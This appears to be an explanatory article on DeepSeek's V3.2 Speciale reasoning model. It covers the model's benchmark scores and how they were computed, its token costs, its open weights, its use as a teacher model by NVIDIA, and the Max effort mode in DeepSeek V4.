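Prompt wording may explain some of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam. When DeepSeek used the exam's official prompt with standard V3.2, the score fell from 25.1 to 23.9.

Speciale scores 29.4 on the firm's overall index and standard V3.2 scores 32.1, according to that page and the site's page on the standard model, *DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3.2*. Speciale's lower score is surprising because it did better on eight tests that appear on both pages, and because the standard model seems to have run without thinking, since its AIME score is only 59%.

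A likely explanation is τ²-bench, the customer service test, which requires tool calls. V3.2 scored 78.9% on it, while Speciale has no score. V3.2's agent index of 55.8 is the average of that score and its 32.6% on Terminal-Bench Hard. Speciale's agent index is its Terminal-Bench Hard score alone, 34.8%, so the two indexes aren't based on the same tasks.

The test's usual harness, Terminus, reads commands from ordinary text, so Speciale could take the test without tool calls. Terminus would also clear Speciale's reasoning at every step. If Artificial Analysis used Terminus, this score is not evidence about keeping reasoning between tool calls either.

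*DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a blog post from December 2025, collects reactions from other testers. In one test it quotes, Speciale averaged 47,000 tokens per answer, compared with 20,000 for standard V3.2. At the reported speed of 30 to 40 tokens per second, an average Speciale answer takes about 20 to 26 minutes.

Speciale was still cheap to run despite its long answers. The same test cost about $3 with Speciale and $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored much lower. On a small mathematics benchmark, Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro for first place at a cost of $1.07, while GPT-5 cost $20.64. Speciale used about 2.5 million tokens on that benchmark. At the same rate, the estimated 231 million tokens for the IOI would cost just under $100.

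Two users were less enthusiastic about Speciale than its scores might suggest. One told Mowshowitz's readers that it was not really as good as standard V3.2 and sometimes got stuck in a loop, though it could be great with very long inputs. The other had found no real use for it. This is limited evidence, but it fits what one might expect of a model trained only on reasoning.

### What happened to the weights

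Speciale remained available after DeepSeek closed the temporary address, because its weights are open. The licence allows commercial use, so other companies can host the model, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale*. Design for Online lists Speciale at $1.20 per million output tokens and standard V3.2 at $0.38, so Speciale users may pay about three times as much per token and also use more tokens.

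DeepSeek can't withdraw the weights the way it withdrew the address. *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* criticises the company for making this kind of irreversible release without mentioning any safety testing.

NVIDIA has used Speciale as a teacher for a much smaller model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. Its training examples included 1.9 million mathematics solutions that Speciale wrote without tools and 1.8 million solutions that standard V3.2 wrote with tool calls. Speciale also wrote about 816,000 examples of proofs and proof reviews.

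The smaller model matched Speciale at the IMO, where both scored 35 points, and at the ICPC finals, where both solved ten problems. At the IOI it scored 439 to Speciale's 492. A former IMO gold medallist graded most of its IMO proofs, and a language model graded one that relied on long calculations. The result suggests that much of Speciale's contest ability can fit into a far smaller model. But Yang and colleagues also used other teachers and extensive reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the result came from Speciale.

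### The "Max" effort in V4

With V4, DeepSeek made long reasoning a setting of the main model, which users can run in Non-think, High or Max mode. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the researchers trained specialists for each mode with different length penalties and context windows, then combined them in one model. Max has a smaller penalty and a longer window than High. In DeepSeek's reasoning tests, the windows were 8K tokens for Non-think, 128K for High and 384K for Max.

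Max also adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt. It tells the model to use "absolute maximum" effort, test its logic against unusual cases and write out every step, including the ideas it rejects.

The scores show what the additional effort gains:

| Test, without tools | Speciale | V4-Flash, High | V4-Flash, Max | V4-Pro, High | V4-Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
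| GPQA Diamond | 85.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Apex | – | 19.1 | 33.0 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

V4-Flash at High roughly matches Speciale, though it is much smaller. Max helps most on Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that every model tested during its construction in August 2025 had failed. Max adds only about one point on GPQA Diamond. For V4-Pro's mathematics tests at Max, DeepSeek also prompted the model to prove its answer rigorously, so the longer reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

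Speciale beat Gemini on easier final-answer contests, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the leading models had saturated tests of this type by May 2026. Harder tests such as Apex have therefore become more useful for comparing models.

Unlike Speciale, V4 can use tools at Max, so DeepSeek could test whether additional reasoning helps an agent. For V4-Pro, going from High to Max raised the score on Terminal Bench 2.0 from 63.3 to 67.9 and on Tool-Decathlon from 49.0 to 51.8. The score on MCPAtlas, another test of work with many tools, fell slightly, from 74.2 to 73.6. The same change raised V4-Flash's BrowseComp score much more, from 53.5 to 73.2.

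*DeepSeek-V4* includes a chart comparing V3.2 and V4 at different levels of effort on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal Bench 2.0. The chart uses "Speciale" as an effort label, in effect treating the separate model as V3.2's highest setting. The researchers conclude from the chart that V4 improves substantially on V3.2 as it uses more computation, and that V4-Pro uses tokens more efficiently on reasoning tasks such as Humanity's Last Exam. They don't discuss Speciale's position in the chart. Speciale also had different training data, so the gap between it and standard V3.2 doesn't reflect effort alone.

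DeepSeek has also kept using the proof method. In one test of V4, the model wrote proofs in ordinary language and discarded those that failed its own checks. The remaining proofs guided an agent that wrote formal versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With this method, V4 got a perfect score of 120 on the 2025 Putnam contest.
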